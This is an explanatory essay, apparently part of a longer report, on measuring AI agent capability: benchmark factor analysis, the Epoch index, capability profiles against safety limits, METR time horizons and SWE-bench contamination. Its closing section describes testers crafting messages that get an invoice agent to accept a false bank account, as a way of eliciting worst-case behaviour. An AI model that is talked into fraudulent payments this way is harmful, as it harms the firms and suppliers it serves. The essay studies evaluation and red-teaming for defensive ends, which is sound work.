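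Other analyses have found different factor structures. Ruan and colleagues cite one in which a single factor explained 85 per cent of performance on two leaderboards and another that needed three factors to explain 82 per cent on a third. The *ADELE technical blog* attributes such conflicts partly to collections of tests that aren't diverse enough. On a newer, broader set of benchmarks, Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* found that the first component captured only about half the variation, though all the large benchmark weights in it were still positive.

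The share also depends on which models are in the sample. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, found a first component of 90 per cent for 19 models on five benchmarks, against the 40 to 60 per cent typical of human intelligence tests. He then split the models by release date and repeated the analysis on four benchmarks:

| Period | Models | Average correlation | Share of first component |
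|---|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 0.72 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 0.90 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 0.73 | 80% |
| From September 2024 | 4 | 0.43 | 64% |

The fall in the last row coincides with the arrival of models trained to reason at length before answering, whose lead over other models was larger in mathematics than in general knowledge. This pattern is suggestive at best, because four models are far too few. With only four models, the first component would account for at least a third of the variation even if the scores were random.

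Krakauer points out that human test-takers are a sample from a population, whereas AI developers build each model to improve on the last. Later models therefore score higher than early ones on almost every test, which raises all the correlations between tests in a sample that spans several years. Similarly, a fourteen-year-old will outscore a four-year-old on almost any test, but that is little evidence about whether arithmetic and spelling draw on the same ability.

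*AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026), the largest of the recent analyses, used the answers of more than 4,000 models on a public leaderboard. It compared six hypotheses about the hidden abilities, or factors, behind the answers and tested how well each predicted held-back answers. With one general factor, the predicted chance of being correct was higher for a correct answer than for a wrong one 90 per cent of the time. Adding a separate factor for each benchmark raised this to 95 per cent. Separate factors without a general one also reached 95 per cent, but they reproduced the correlations between the answers much less well. The data therefore support a general factor but also show that it does not capture everything. The paper even found that, as models grow, progress on one benchmark can accompany worse performance on another. Many of the 4,000 models are modified copies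 of a few originals, so the sample is less varied than its size suggests.

### How the Epoch index works

Even if a general factor exists, a plain average is a flawed way to compare models in practice. Developers rarely test two models on the same benchmarks, and scores from tests of different difficulty aren't comparable, as with Burden's easy and hard mazes. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) adapts a method from item response theory, the branch of psychometrics that estimates test-takers' ability and question difficulty together. The Epoch Capabilities Index, which Epoch AI updates as new results arrive, is based on this method.

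The method gives each model $m$ a capability $C_m$, and each benchmark $b$ a difficulty $D_b$ and a slope $\alpha_b$. The predicted score is

$$\text{score}(m,b) = \sigma\big(\alpha_b\,(C_m - D_b)\big),$$

where $\sigma$ is the same S-shaped curve that Romero-Alvarado and colleagues use for capabilities. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50 per cent. The slope is steep when a benchmark's questions are all about equally hard, because a small gain in capability then carries a model from failing most of them to passing most of them.

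Suppose there are two benchmarks, both with a slope of 1, and the easy one has a difficulty of 0. An old model takes only the easy benchmark and scores 50 per cent, so its capability is 0. A second model scores 88 per cent on the easy benchmark, so its capability is 2. It also scores 50 per cent on the hard benchmark, so that benchmark's difficulty is also 2. A new model takes only the hard benchmark and scores 73 per cent, which puts its capability one unit above that difficulty, at 3. The old and new models have never taken the same test, but the second model took both, so all three can be placed on the same scale. The method predicts that the old model would score about 12 per cent on the hard benchmark.

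Real scores never fit together so neatly, so a computer searches for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that bring the predicted scores as close as possible to the real ones. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible pairs. They use each model's average score on a benchmark rather than its answers to individual questions, because many developers publish only averages. Splitting a benchmark into two halves would therefore roughly double its influence on the result, even though the questions would be the same.

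The fit is good for such a simple model. For benchmarks with more than 40 scores, its predictions account for 81 per cent of the variation on average. Ho and colleagues nevertheless say it is "of course not the case" that one number can cleanly capture an AI model's capabilities. They made that assumption to find out how well the simplest version would work.

### What a difference on the scale means

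The formula uses only the gap between capability and difficulty, so adding the same amount to every capability and every difficulty leaves all the predictions unchanged. Doubling every capability and difficulty while halving the slopes also leaves them unchanged. The zero and the unit are therefore arbitrary, as they are for temperature in Celsius. Ho and colleagues fixed them by giving one benchmark a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. The published index instead sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Because the zero is arbitrary, these scores do not mean that GPT-5 is 15 per cent more capable.

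Differences between capability values are more informative than the values themselves. In the paper's units, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60, o1-mini 2.16 and GPT-5 2.65. That puts o1-mini about halfway between GPT-4 and GPT-5, whatever zero and unit the scale uses. Differences can also be converted into changes in test results: on a benchmark with a slope of 1, one extra unit of capability multiplies the odds of success by 2.7. This raises a score of 50 per cent to 73, but a score of 88 only to 95 because it is already close to 100.

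Epoch AI describes the scale as linear, so that a ten-point gain should in theory be equally impressive at 100 and at 140. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* objects that modelling assumptions dictate these intervals, as they do for IQ. The objection is correct, and a little algebra shows why. Replace each capability and difficulty by its exponential, $C' = e^{C}$ and $D' = e^{D}$. The formula becomes

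$$\text{score}(m,b) = \frac{C_m'^{\,\alpha_b}}{C_m'^{\,\alpha_b} + D_b'^{\,\alpha_b}},$$

which predicts exactly the same scores. But three models at 1, 2 and 3 on the old scale are at 2.7, 7.4 and 20.1 on the new one, so steady progress has turned into accelerating progress. No benchmark result can show which scale is the true one. The order of the models survives the change, as does every prediction about a benchmark, but a statement that capability "grew twice as much" this year holds only on the chosen scale.

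Ho and colleagues found that the index tracks the logarithm of an agent's time horizon. The time horizon is the length of task, measured in skilled-human working time, that the agent completes in 50% of attempts. When the index was launched, a five-point gain corresponded to roughly a doubling of the time horizon. As long as this relationship holds, it gives points on the index a practical meaning outside the benchmarks.

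### Profiles and safety boundaries

The firm wants an agent that is good at checking invoices and bad at fraud, but even on a perfect scale, a single number would combine the two abilities. A capability profile reports them separately. Hyland and colleagues illustrate the idea with a radar plot, which has one axis for each kind of capability running outwards from the centre. Their six axes are reasoning, knowledge, coding, planning, tools and verification. A green line marks the task profile, a red line further out marks the safety boundary, and a shaded area shows the agent's capabilities.

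In symbols, if the agent's level on axis $i$ is $x_i$, the task profile is $t_i$ and the safety boundary is $s_i$, a suitable agent satisfies

$$t_i \le x_i \le s_i \quad \text{for every axis } i.$$

If the task requires more than the boundary allows on even one axis, no single agent is suitable. The firm then has to change the task, divide it between agents or add a safeguard that moves the boundary.

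The firm is comparing two agents for the invoice job, each rated from 0 to 100 on three axes. It sets a limit of 50 on persuasion, the dangerous axis, because a persuasive agent could talk a supplier or a clerk into accepting a false bank account.

| Agent | Reading documents | Matching records | Persuasion | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| B | 90 | 80 | 10 | 60 |

The two agents tie on a leaderboard, but A exceeds the limit and B is far below it. If the job requires scores of 75 for reading and 70 for matching, A is also too weak to do it, and the firm could not tell from the average which agent is suitable and which is both useless and dangerous.

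Giving persuasion more weight does not solve the problem. Weights of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8 separate A, which scores 60, from B, which scores 25. But with the same weights, an agent at (0, 0, 60) breaks the limit and scores 48, while one at (100, 100, 45) stays within it and scores 56. As long as reading or matching has any weight, a high score there can push the total of an agent within the limit above that of an agent that breaks it. Only a score that ignores both axes avoids this, and that score is just the persuasion entry of the profile. The first component has the same problem because it is also a weighted sum.

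Hyland and colleagues' diagram shows a team of agents as the convex hull of the members' profiles, the smallest shape without dents that contains them all. Among other caveats, they warn that real capabilities may combine in other ways. The geometry is another reason for caution. Suppose that on a six-axis plot one agent scores 90 on the first axis, another scores 90 on the third, and both score only 10 on the second, which lies between them. The edge of the hull crosses the second axis at 45, but that figure can change if the axes are reordered, even when both agents' scores stay the same.

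Their second caveat, which matters more for safety, is that a combination of modest capabilities may be enough to cause harm even if each is within its own limit. Suppose an agent can commit fraud once its levels of persuasion and knowledge of the firm's procedures add up to more than 80. An agent at 45 on both stays within a limit of 50 on each but can still commit the fraud, while an agent at 60 and 10 exceeds a limit and can't. For such cases, Hyland and colleagues replace the boundary made of separate limits with a risk profile, a region that the agent's own profile must not touch. The "lethal trifecta" of access to private records, exposure to strangers' text and the ability to send messages out is an example, since the firm may have good reasons to allow any two of the three.

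They also call their six axes largely illustrative, and finding axes that are both relevant and controllable remains an open problem. Choosing the axes is the weakest point of the approach. A single number can at least be calculated from the data by a known method, whereas whoever draws up a profile has to choose its axes, either from correlations between scores or from the demands that tasks make. The profile will not show a danger that none of its axes measures.

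### Agents that nobody can rank

Comparing two agents' profiles often doesn't show which agent is more capable. One agent is clearly at least as capable as another if its level is at least as high on every axis, so an agent at (95, 85, 65) is more capable than both A and B. But A is ahead of B on persuasion and behind it on the other two axes, so neither ranks above the other. Mathematicians call this a partial ordering, an order in which some pairs have no ranking.

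Pairs of agents in which each beats the other on some axis become more common as the number of axes grows. If levels on different axes were unrelated, two randomly chosen agents would have a clear ranking half the time with two axes, a quarter of the time with three and about 3 per cent of the time with six. Real benchmarks are correlated, so clear rankings are much more common than that. A model from 2026 will be ahead of one from 2020 on practically everything. Pairs without a clear ranking are mainly models of similar strength, which are the ones a buyer is likely to be comparing.

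The firm can usually make a safety decision with only a partial ordering of agents, though this would be a serious defect in a league table. It has to know whether agent B is within the firm's limits, and it can answer that without deciding whether B is better than A. The partial ordering also saves some work, because if one agent has passed every upper limit, any agent whose levels are no higher on any axis passes too, provided the axes include everything that matters.

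Setting more limits leads to more mistakes. If each of six limits has a test with a 5 per cent chance of wrongly reporting a breach, and the errors are independent, an agent within all six limits has about a one in four chance of failing at least one test. A firm or regulator will therefore want to measure capability on only a few axes and test each one well.

### Uneven success at OpenAI

For agents already in use, an average success rate can hide large differences between tasks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often coding agents complete research tasks without human help. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), the estimate was 79 per cent for monitoring training runs and 25 per cent for writing inference and serving code, the software that runs a finished model for its users. A manager who knew only that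 the agents succeed about half the time would trust them too little to monitor training runs and far too much to write that code.

These figures are consistent with a single number for capability. An index like Epoch's predicts that an agent will do worse on harder tasks, and with a slope of 1 it would reproduce both figures if writing serving code were 2.4 units harder than monitoring a run. One number per agent could not reproduce a reversal, where each of two agents is ahead on a different job. That would happen here if a rival agent scored 60 per cent at monitoring and 40 per cent at writing serving code.

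Other results from the same study fit a single measure of capability fairly well. Between March and October, success on tasks that would take a person two to four hours rose from 23 to 46 per cent, and on tasks of four to eight hours from 13 to 35 per cent. The odds of success grew by a factor of 2.9 on the shorter tasks and 3.6 on the longer ones, which is roughly what one would expect if an increase in a single underlying capability had improved both.

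Models' relative strengths do reverse between some other benchmarks. Ho and colleagues found that Anthropic's Claude models did better than the index predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, while several did worse than predicted on GeoBench, an image benchmark. Google's Gemini models did better than predicted on GeoBench, and at least one did worse than predicted on SWE-bench Verified. Epoch AI found the same pattern in its second component. Models that score high on this component tend to be strong at agentic tasks and weak at vision and advanced mathematics. It is called "Claudiness" because the top five models are all Claude models. The component is only borderline significant, and the remaining ones look like noise.

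### Whether the departures are small enough to ignore

A defender of the single number can argue that if the general factor explains 80 or 90 per cent of the variation, these objections concern only the small remainder, and a profile adds expense but little information.

One weakness of this reply is that statistical variation is measured in squared distances, so a small share of it can correspond to a fairly large number of points. Suppose models' scores on a persuasion test have a standard deviation, or typical spread, of 20 points, and the general factor explains 90 per cent of the variation. Predictions from the general factor are then typically off by $20 \times \sqrt{0.1}$, or about 6 points. If the errors follow a bell curve, an agent predicted to score 45 has roughly a one in five chance of scoring above the limit of 50.

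The 90 per cent figure also depends on comparing models of very different strength. Suppose that, across several years of models, the general factor contributes a variance of 9 and the specific abilities contribute 1, so the general factor explains 90 per cent of the total. Among models released within a few months of one another, the general variance might shrink to 1 while the specific variance stays the same, which would reduce the general factor's share to 50 per cent. Decisions about one new agent, or about two rivals, usually involve a similarly narrow range.

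An analysis can find departures from a general index only in areas that someone has tested. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* gives separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity. For the first two, the researchers could reuse benchmarks from the general index, but for cybersecurity they had to add 34 because the general collection contained almost none. The general index would therefore hardly have shown that a model was unusually good at offensive hacking, which is one of the four risks that developers must always assess under the EU's Code of Practice. Epoch AI warns that highly specialised models may receive low scores even if they are very capable in their own field.

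A five-point departure from the general score on one of these indices is not trivial either. A model with 160 for mathematics and 155 overall performs on mathematics benchmarks like a typical model with a general score of 160. When the index began, a five-point gap on the general scale corresponded to about a doubling of the time horizon.

How far the departures can grow depends on why scores rise together. Epoch AI contrasts two possibilities. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability determines performance on tasks that look unrelated, so improving it improves performance on all of them. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, and scores rise together because customers want all of them and developers pay to improve each one. Benchmark results would look much the same in both worlds. Claudiness and the large sums developers spend on specialised training data are both slight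 evidence for the contingent world. Epoch AI suggests testing models on something unusual that they can't have practised, but outsiders don't know what the models saw in training.

The answer matters to anyone who wants to build the kind of agent Hyland and colleagues describe. In a deep world, agent B could hardly exist, because whatever raised its reading score to 90 would have raised its persuasion score too. A single number would then describe agents well, and the firm could stay below its limit on persuasion only by accepting a weaker invoice agent or restricting what the agent is permitted to do. In a contingent world, B is feasible, and it is valuable to the firm only because its scores depart from what the general factor predicts. The high correlations in past data would predict B's scores poorly, because they come from models whose developers were trying to improve everything at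 once. A developer who trained an agent specifically for fraud would produce an equally large departure in the other direction.

So safety decisions depend on the departures, at least when an agent is near a limit, but the single number is still useful as a first filter. With a typical error of 6 points, an agent with a predicted persuasion level below about 38 has less than a one in forty chance of exceeding 50. A firm might reasonably skip the expensive persuasion test for such an agent, but only if it knows the size of the error from models whose persuasion was measured and has some assurance that nobody trained this agent to be persuasive.

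## Whether a measure predicts success on new tasks and in real use

Burden argues that evaluation is for prediction, because calling a system fit for purpose means forecasting how it will perform after the test. A firm can rely on a general score instead of running its own persuasion test only if someone has compared earlier predictions based on that score with actual results. Few published scores come with such a comparison.

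### Reliability and validity

Suppose the firm tests its invoice agent on three samples of 100 invoices from last year's files, and the agent gets 92, 91 and 93 right. The test is reliable, meaning that repeated measurements of the same agent give similar results.

The agent may still not be matching invoices. If a clerk stamped every approved invoice "PAID" before filing it, the agent could get most answers right by looking for the stamp. The test would then have poor construct validity, which means it would do a poor job of measuring what its makers say it measures. More samples from the same files would not expose the problem, because the approved invoices among them would also be stamped.

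Predictive validity is the degree to which the score forecasts the agent's errors in March. Here it doesn't forecast them, because new invoices arrive unstamped. A measure can also predict well without measuring any ability. For example, the number of pages in an invoice might forecast the agent's mistakes accurately. An excellent reading test might forecast very little if nearly all the agent's mistakes are in arithmetic. Burden follows psychologists in treating predictive validity as one part of construct validity, but a firm should check the two separately, because it can't tell when a forecast will stop working unless it knows why the forecast works.

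Poor reliability limits how well a test can predict anything. If $r_{XX}$ is the correlation between two repetitions of a test, and $r_{XY}$ is the test's correlation with some later outcome, then, provided the errors are random,

$$|r_{XY}| \le \sqrt{r_{XX}}.$$

A test whose repetitions correlate at 0.64 cannot correlate above 0.8 with the errors in March, however relevant its questions are.

For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean et al., 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 language model benchmarks for evidence of construct validity. Many of the benchmarks aimed to measure something abstract, such as reasoning, but used a vague or disputed definition of it. Only 16 per cent of the benchmarks came with statistical tests for comparing models, so readers of the rest could not easily tell whether a two-point lead was real or noise.

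### What a measure has to predict

The firm might want to know how its current agent will handle a new supplier's invoices, how the agent will perform after the vendor replaces its model, or how many wrong payments will reach the clerk's queue next quarter. These are predictions about new tasks, new models and deployment, and a measure's success at predicting one is weak evidence that it will predict the others. In deployment, suppliers reply, clerks make corrections, and fraudsters adapt. Burden uses the term external validity for how far a result holds outside the conditions of the study.

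For new tasks, a forecaster usually gives each task a probability of success, and researchers score these probabilities in two ways. Calibration is the match between probabilities and frequencies: of the invoices given a 90 per cent chance, about 90 per cent should turn out right. To measure it, researchers sort $N$ forecasts into bins and calculate

$$\text{calibration error} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,|s_b - p_b|,$$

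where bin $b$ holds $n_b$ forecasts with an average probability of $p_b$, and $s_b$ is the share of successes. Discrimination is the chance that a randomly chosen success received a higher probability than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting as half. A score of 1 is perfect, and 0.5 is no better than tossing a coin.

Suppose the agent gets 76 of 80 typed invoices right and 10 of 20 handwritten ones. A forecaster who gives every invoice an 86 per cent chance is perfectly calibrated but has a discrimination of 0.5. A second forecaster, who gives typed invoices a 95 per cent chance and handwritten ones 50 per cent, is equally well calibrated and has a discrimination of 0.80. The second forecast is more useful because a clerk who uses it to check only the 20 handwritten invoices will catch 10 of the 14 errors.

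A forecast for a new model or a deployment often covers just one figure, such as the rate of wrong payments, and its score is the size of the difference between the forecast and the actual figure. The error must always be measured on cases that were not used to build the forecast.

### Matching abilities to demands

*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) rates tasks and models on the same 18 scales so that results from one set of tasks can apply to another. Each scale runs from 0, for a task that does not need the ability, to 5 and above. Eleven scales cover cognitive abilities such as logical reasoning and verbal comprehension, and five cover fields of knowledge. The last two cover how unusual the task is and how long a competent person would need for it. A separate figure records how likely a guess is to be wrong.

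GPT-4o, a language model, rated the demands of 16,108 questions from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks on a set of scales. On a sample of questions, its ratings had an average correlation of 0.86 with the consensus of five people. The ratings also revealed problems of construct validity. For example, a civil-service exam that claims to measure logical reasoning makes considerable demands on most of the other scales.

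To measure a model's ability on one scale, the researchers took the questions that demanded at least as much on that scale as on any other. They plotted the model's success rate at each level of demand and fitted an S-shaped curve. The model's ability is the level at which it succeeds half the time. Llama 3.1 405B, Meta's largest model in the study, had an ability of 4.3 in knowledge of the natural sciences and answered 62 per cent of those questions correctly. If a tester added 500 copies of each of the hardest questions, the model's average would fall below 40 per cent, but its ability would still be 4.3. Burden's capability-oriented evaluation requires this kind of stability. Adding new models doesn't change the figure either, whereas in item response theory each model's estimate depends on the others.

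Comparing an agent's abilities with a task's demands then gives a forecast. If the invoice agent has level 4 in reading and arithmetic but only level 2 in tax law, it should fail on an invoice that requires level 4 in tax law, and the firm can trace the failure to that gap. For their main results, Zhou and colleagues used a more flexible method, training a separate forecaster for each of 15 models to turn a question's demand ratings into a probability of success. They compared these forecasters with a language model trained to predict success from the question's text.

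| New to the forecaster | Discrimination, from demands | Calibration error, from demands | Discrimination, from text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions only | 0.84 | 0.01 | 0.84 |
| Whole tasks | 0.81 | 0.02 | 0.79 |
| Whole benchmarks | 0.75 | 0.04 | 0.69 |

The two methods discriminate equally well on familiar tasks, so the demand ratings offer a predictive advantage only on new ones. The forecasters also train much faster, taking 4 seconds each against 300 hours for the language model. Just six of the scales predicted nearly as well as the full set, which should encourage a firm that can measure only a few.

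*ADeLe*, Microsoft's web summary of the research, reports about 88 per cent accuracy in predicting how models such as GPT-4o perform on new tasks. That figure seems to be the discrimination score of 0.88 for GPT-4o on familiar tasks, which is not a percentage of correct predictions. On unfamiliar benchmarks, the score was 0.83.

The decline was steeper for models trained to reason at length. For OpenAI's o1, the strongest of the 15, discrimination fell from 0.85 on familiar tasks to 0.71 on unfamiliar benchmarks. Zhou and colleagues attribute this partly to a shortage of questions hard enough for such models to get wrong. Agents now run on much stronger models than o1, so the same questions would probably be even worse at predicting their failures. The collection also contains few tasks that require an agent to act, observe the result and adapt, which is most of what the invoice agent does.

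### From questions to jobs

A firm that wants to use this method needs ratings for its own work. Prunty, Tešić and colleagues tried to supply them in *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks* (August 2026). They used the same method of rating benchmark questions to profile six AI systems on 18 capabilities they chose, including kinds of memory and social understanding. They then asked 410 employees in six occupational fields how important each capability was for their work.

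They argue for doing this because a firm can manage predictable failures. An agent that always fails on handwritten invoices may be easier to deploy than a more accurate one whose errors are unpredictable, because the firm can send those invoices to a clerk.

However, the employees rated importance rather than the level of ability their work required, because having them rate every instance of every activity would have been impractical. The suitability score is therefore a weighted match and does not test whether a system meets a minimum level. An agent at level 5 on every capability but one, and at level 0 on that one, would still average 4.5 if the missing capability had a weight of 10 per cent. If that capability is recognising that a supplier is lying, the firm has a serious problem, but the score is only half a point lower.

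Prunty and colleagues also profiled models without tools. A calculator could make up for weak arithmetic, and a payment system with confusing menus could cause a model that reasons well to fail. They checked their method on synthetic agents with known abilities, which supports the ability estimates but not forecasts of performance at work. They present the scores as a way to choose candidates for a pilot, much as an aptitude test helps an employer draw up a shortlist but doesn't replace the probationary period.

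### How the time horizon works

The most widely cited measure of agents uses only one of Zhou and colleagues' scales, the time a competent person needs. METR, an evaluation organisation in Berkeley, pays skilled people to do a set of tasks, records how long they take, and then has AI agents attempt the same tasks. According to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, each model made about eight attempts at each task, and METR then fitted a logistic curve to the results:

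$$P(\text{success}) = \sigma\big(\beta\,(\log_2 h - \log_2 t)\big).$$

Here $t$ is the human time for the task, $\sigma$ is the S-shaped curve from earlier sections, and $\beta$ sets how fast the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When $t$ equals $h$, the chance of success is one half, so $h$ is the 50 per cent time horizon. The horizon measures difficulty by human time, so an agent with a two-hour horizon may finish a two-hour task in minutes.

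METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* also reports an 80 per cent horizon, which is more relevant to anyone who needs dependable results. Setting the left side to 0.8 and solving for $t$ gives

$$h_{80} = h \times 2^{-1.39/\beta},$$

where 1.39 is the natural logarithm of 4, the odds of success at 80 per cent. A forum user, tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, quoted METR's horizons for GPT-5 as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50 per cent and 25 minutes at 80 per cent. The first is about 5.5 times the second, so $\beta$ is about 0.56, and each doubling of task length multiplies the odds of success by 0.57. Extending the curve to 99 per cent gives a horizon of roughly half a minute. Nobody should take that last figure literally, because a curve fitted mostly to middling success rates is a poor guide to rare failures, but a firm that needs 99 correct payments in 100 can't get much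 reassurance from a horizon of two hours.

### Predicting the next models

METR researchers published the first results in March 2025 in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025). They estimated that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then one of the best models, had a horizon of about 50 minutes, and found that horizons had been doubling about every seven months since 2019. In *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), METR added that the doubling time might have shortened to four months in 2024.

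In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 2026), Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and estimated a doubling time of about 3.6 months. If the slope is the same as GPT-5's, a 27-hour horizon at 50 per cent success corresponds to about 5 hours at 80 per cent. With a steeper slope of 1, it would correspond to about 10 hours.

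These figures allow a rough test of the 2025 trend as a forecast. Starting from 50 minutes, doubling every seven months for 20 months would have led to a horizon of 6 hours, and doubling every four months would have led to just under 27 hours. The faster rate therefore predicted the new models' results very well, while the slower rate, based on the longer record, was too low by a factor of more than four. The close agreement is partly luck, because the tasks have changed in the meantime.

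Assessments of individual forecasts also shifted as new results came in. In January 2026, the researcher Ajeya Cotra gave a median forecast of a 24-hour horizon by the end of the year. By March, a new model's measured horizon was about 12 hours, and Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, called her software forecasts "much too conservative". With a month of the year left, the longest measured horizon was only slightly above her original median.

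The March estimate of Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon was very uncertain. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. The model solved some of the hardest tasks in the set, so the results gave little evidence of where its ability ended. Joel Becker of METR told Lee that adding or removing a single task might have moved the estimate to 8 or 20 hours. Earlier models were easier to measure. When METR (2026) re-estimated the horizons of 14 models with a revised set of tasks, most of the new estimates fell within the old confidence intervals.

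The human times are another source of error. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data, allowing for error in these times, and the doubling time moved by less than 10 per cent in every variation. But a systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. For example, if METR's testers were all twice as fast as ordinary programmers, every horizon would be half as long as it should be, but the rate of growth would be unaffected. Such an error matters little to a forecaster who wants to know how fast horizons are growing, but it is a serious problem for a regulator who wants to set a limit at 24 hours, because a horizon measured at 27 hours could really be 12 or 62.

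### From the horizon to real work

METR's original set contained only software and research tasks, so an hour on its scale is an hour of a programmer's work and may correspond to a much longer or shorter time for a clerk. The tasks also had answers that a program could check, and real work often doesn't. To test judgement, METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff did not consider any of the designs useful, although the newest models had improved from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar" within a year.

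Horizons are also shorter in AI companies' internal data on AI at work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) converted models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index into 80 per cent horizons, which were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's.

OpenAI's success rates for October support the same conclusion. They were 46 per cent on tasks of two to four hours and 35 per cent on tasks of four to eight hours. A logistic curve through these two points gives a 50 per cent horizon of a little over two hours and an 80 per cent horizon of about 15 minutes. A fit to two points is crude, but even a large error would leave both horizons far below METR's 27 hours.

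Part of the gap may come from error in Naam's conversion, or from employees sometimes handing over tasks that nobody could complete as described. The agents at OpenAI were also not necessarily the ones with the longest horizons on METR's tasks. Still, these effects would have to be very large to explain a factor of 33. The horizon has predicted new models' results on tidy software tasks fairly well, but it has been a poor guide to how long a task an employee can safely hand over.

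### SWE-bench Verified and the missing releases

SWE-bench Verified looked much closer to real work. It has 500 problems from real open-source software projects, each with automatic tests that check whether a model's code change solves it. Developers treated it as the standard measure of coding ability for a while, but in February 2026 OpenAI declared that it had lost its value. Epoch AI explains in *SWE-bench Verified* (2026) that models had seen some of the problems in training, and that many of the tests OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions.

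Memorised answers raise a model's score, while faulty tests lower it, so the score could be about right by accident. A higher score for the next model could mean better coding, better memory of the answers, or better guesses about what a faulty test checks for. All three improvements would be repeatable, so the benchmark could stay reliable while losing construct validity.

Even a correct pass was weak evidence that a change was good enough to use. In a follow-up cited by a review on the blog emptysqua.re, METR found that the projects' maintainers would have rejected about half of the agents' changes that passed the tests. Maintainers care about things the tests don't check, like readable code and consistency with the rest of the project.

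Coding activity can also be a poor predictor of finished software. *AI boosts worker productivity* (MIT Sloan, 2026) describes a study by Demirer, Musolff and Yang, which found that AI raised programmers' coding activity by up to 180 per cent but software releases by only 30 per cent. Downloads did not rise to match either.

The shortfall doesn't prove that the extra code was poor. If writing code takes 36 per cent of the time needed for a release, and AI makes that part 2.8 times as fast while everything else stays the same, the whole process becomes only 1.3 times as fast:

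$$\frac{1}{0.64 + 0.36/2.8} \approx 1.3.$$

That would be enough to produce a 30 per cent rise with no loss of quality. Low-quality code that took longer to review would produce the same pattern, and we can't tell from the two totals which explanation is right. The invoice agent could be limited in the same way. If it prepares payments three times as fast but the clerk approves them at the old speed, suppliers will not get their money any sooner. A test of the agent alone could therefore measure its ability correctly but lead to a wrong forecast for the firm.

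### When someone changes the agent

All this evidence concerns agents as their developers built them. But a firm that wants to restrict an agent has to predict what will happen with the restriction in place, and a correlation that was accurate before may no longer hold.

Take the duplicate invoices that an agent without memory might pay. Suppose the firm compares agents from several vendors and finds that those with long memories catch 90 per cent of duplicates and those with short memories 60 per cent. It buys one with a long memory and then, to protect suppliers' data, shortens the memory. The comparison suggests that the agent will now catch 60 per cent. But the vendors who offer long memories may also use stronger models. A strong model might search the payment history instead and still catch 88 per cent. Or it might have relied on its memory completely and now catch almost none. In the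 notation for interventions from earlier, the firm has measured

$$P(\text{catch} \mid \text{memory} = \text{short})$$

and needs

$$P(\text{catch} \mid do(\text{memory} = \text{short})).$$

More data from unaltered agents would make the first figure more precise without bringing it any closer to the second.

Zhou and colleagues' results don't establish their claim that the method allows "causal" explanation, including predictions about what would happen if a model's ability rose or a task's demands fell. They observed 15 finished models and didn't test these predictions by changing a single ability in any of them. They compared large models with small ones, and models that reason at length with models that don't, but such models differ in many ways at once. A low rating in tax law may well be why an agent fails on a tax invoice, but it may also be a sign that the model is small, in which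 case teaching it tax law would not help much.

A high score on SWE-bench Verified was decent evidence of coding skill when models had not seen its problems. Training on those problems then raised scores without necessarily improving the skill, so a high score was no longer good evidence of it.

A firm that deploys an agent unchanged can reasonably accept a well-calibrated forecast without knowing why it holds, if the firm keeps checking the forecast against results as its suppliers and their invoices change. If the firm plans to shorten the agent's memory, it should first test the change in a trial and count the duplicate invoices that get through.

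## Measuring the most an agent could do

A trial with a shortened memory can show the firm how many duplicate invoices to expect from honest suppliers. To plan for a dishonest supplier, the firm also needs to know the worst that someone could get the agent to do. If the agent queues a payment to a false account during a test, the firm knows that this can happen. If it doesn't, the firm knows only that these testers failed with the messages they tried. A tester's success sets a lower limit on what the agent can do, but the firm needs an upper limit to decide whether the agent is safe.

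### The best result within a budget

To elicit an agent's best performance, testers can vary its prompts, tools and computing time, or train it further. On the conditional analysis, one favourable set-up is enough for a model to have a capability, so testers should report the best result they found and how hard they looked for it. Let $E_B$ be all the set-ups that someone could find and run with a budget $B$ of money, time and skill. The measured capability of agent $\pi$ on task family $M$ is then

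$$C_B(\pi, M) = \max_{e \in E_B} C(\pi, M, e),$$

where $e$ stands for the resources and conditions together. A larger budget adds set-ups and removes none, so $C_B$ can only stay the same or rise as $B$ grows.

Suppose two testers spend two days on an agent that processes invoices, and their best message gets it to accept a false bank account in 4 per cent of attempts. A fraudster with two months can do at least as well and perhaps far better. The 4 per cent is therefore an upper limit only for people with no more money, time and skill than the testers. Attackers can also do more after the test, as computing gets cheaper and people share prompts that work.

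The firm can also limit the resources outsiders can put into an attack. If it blocks a sender after five rejected messages, the testers need to cover only attacks of up to five messages. A fraudster with a hundred email addresses would get around that rule, so the testers should also try attacks from multiple addresses.

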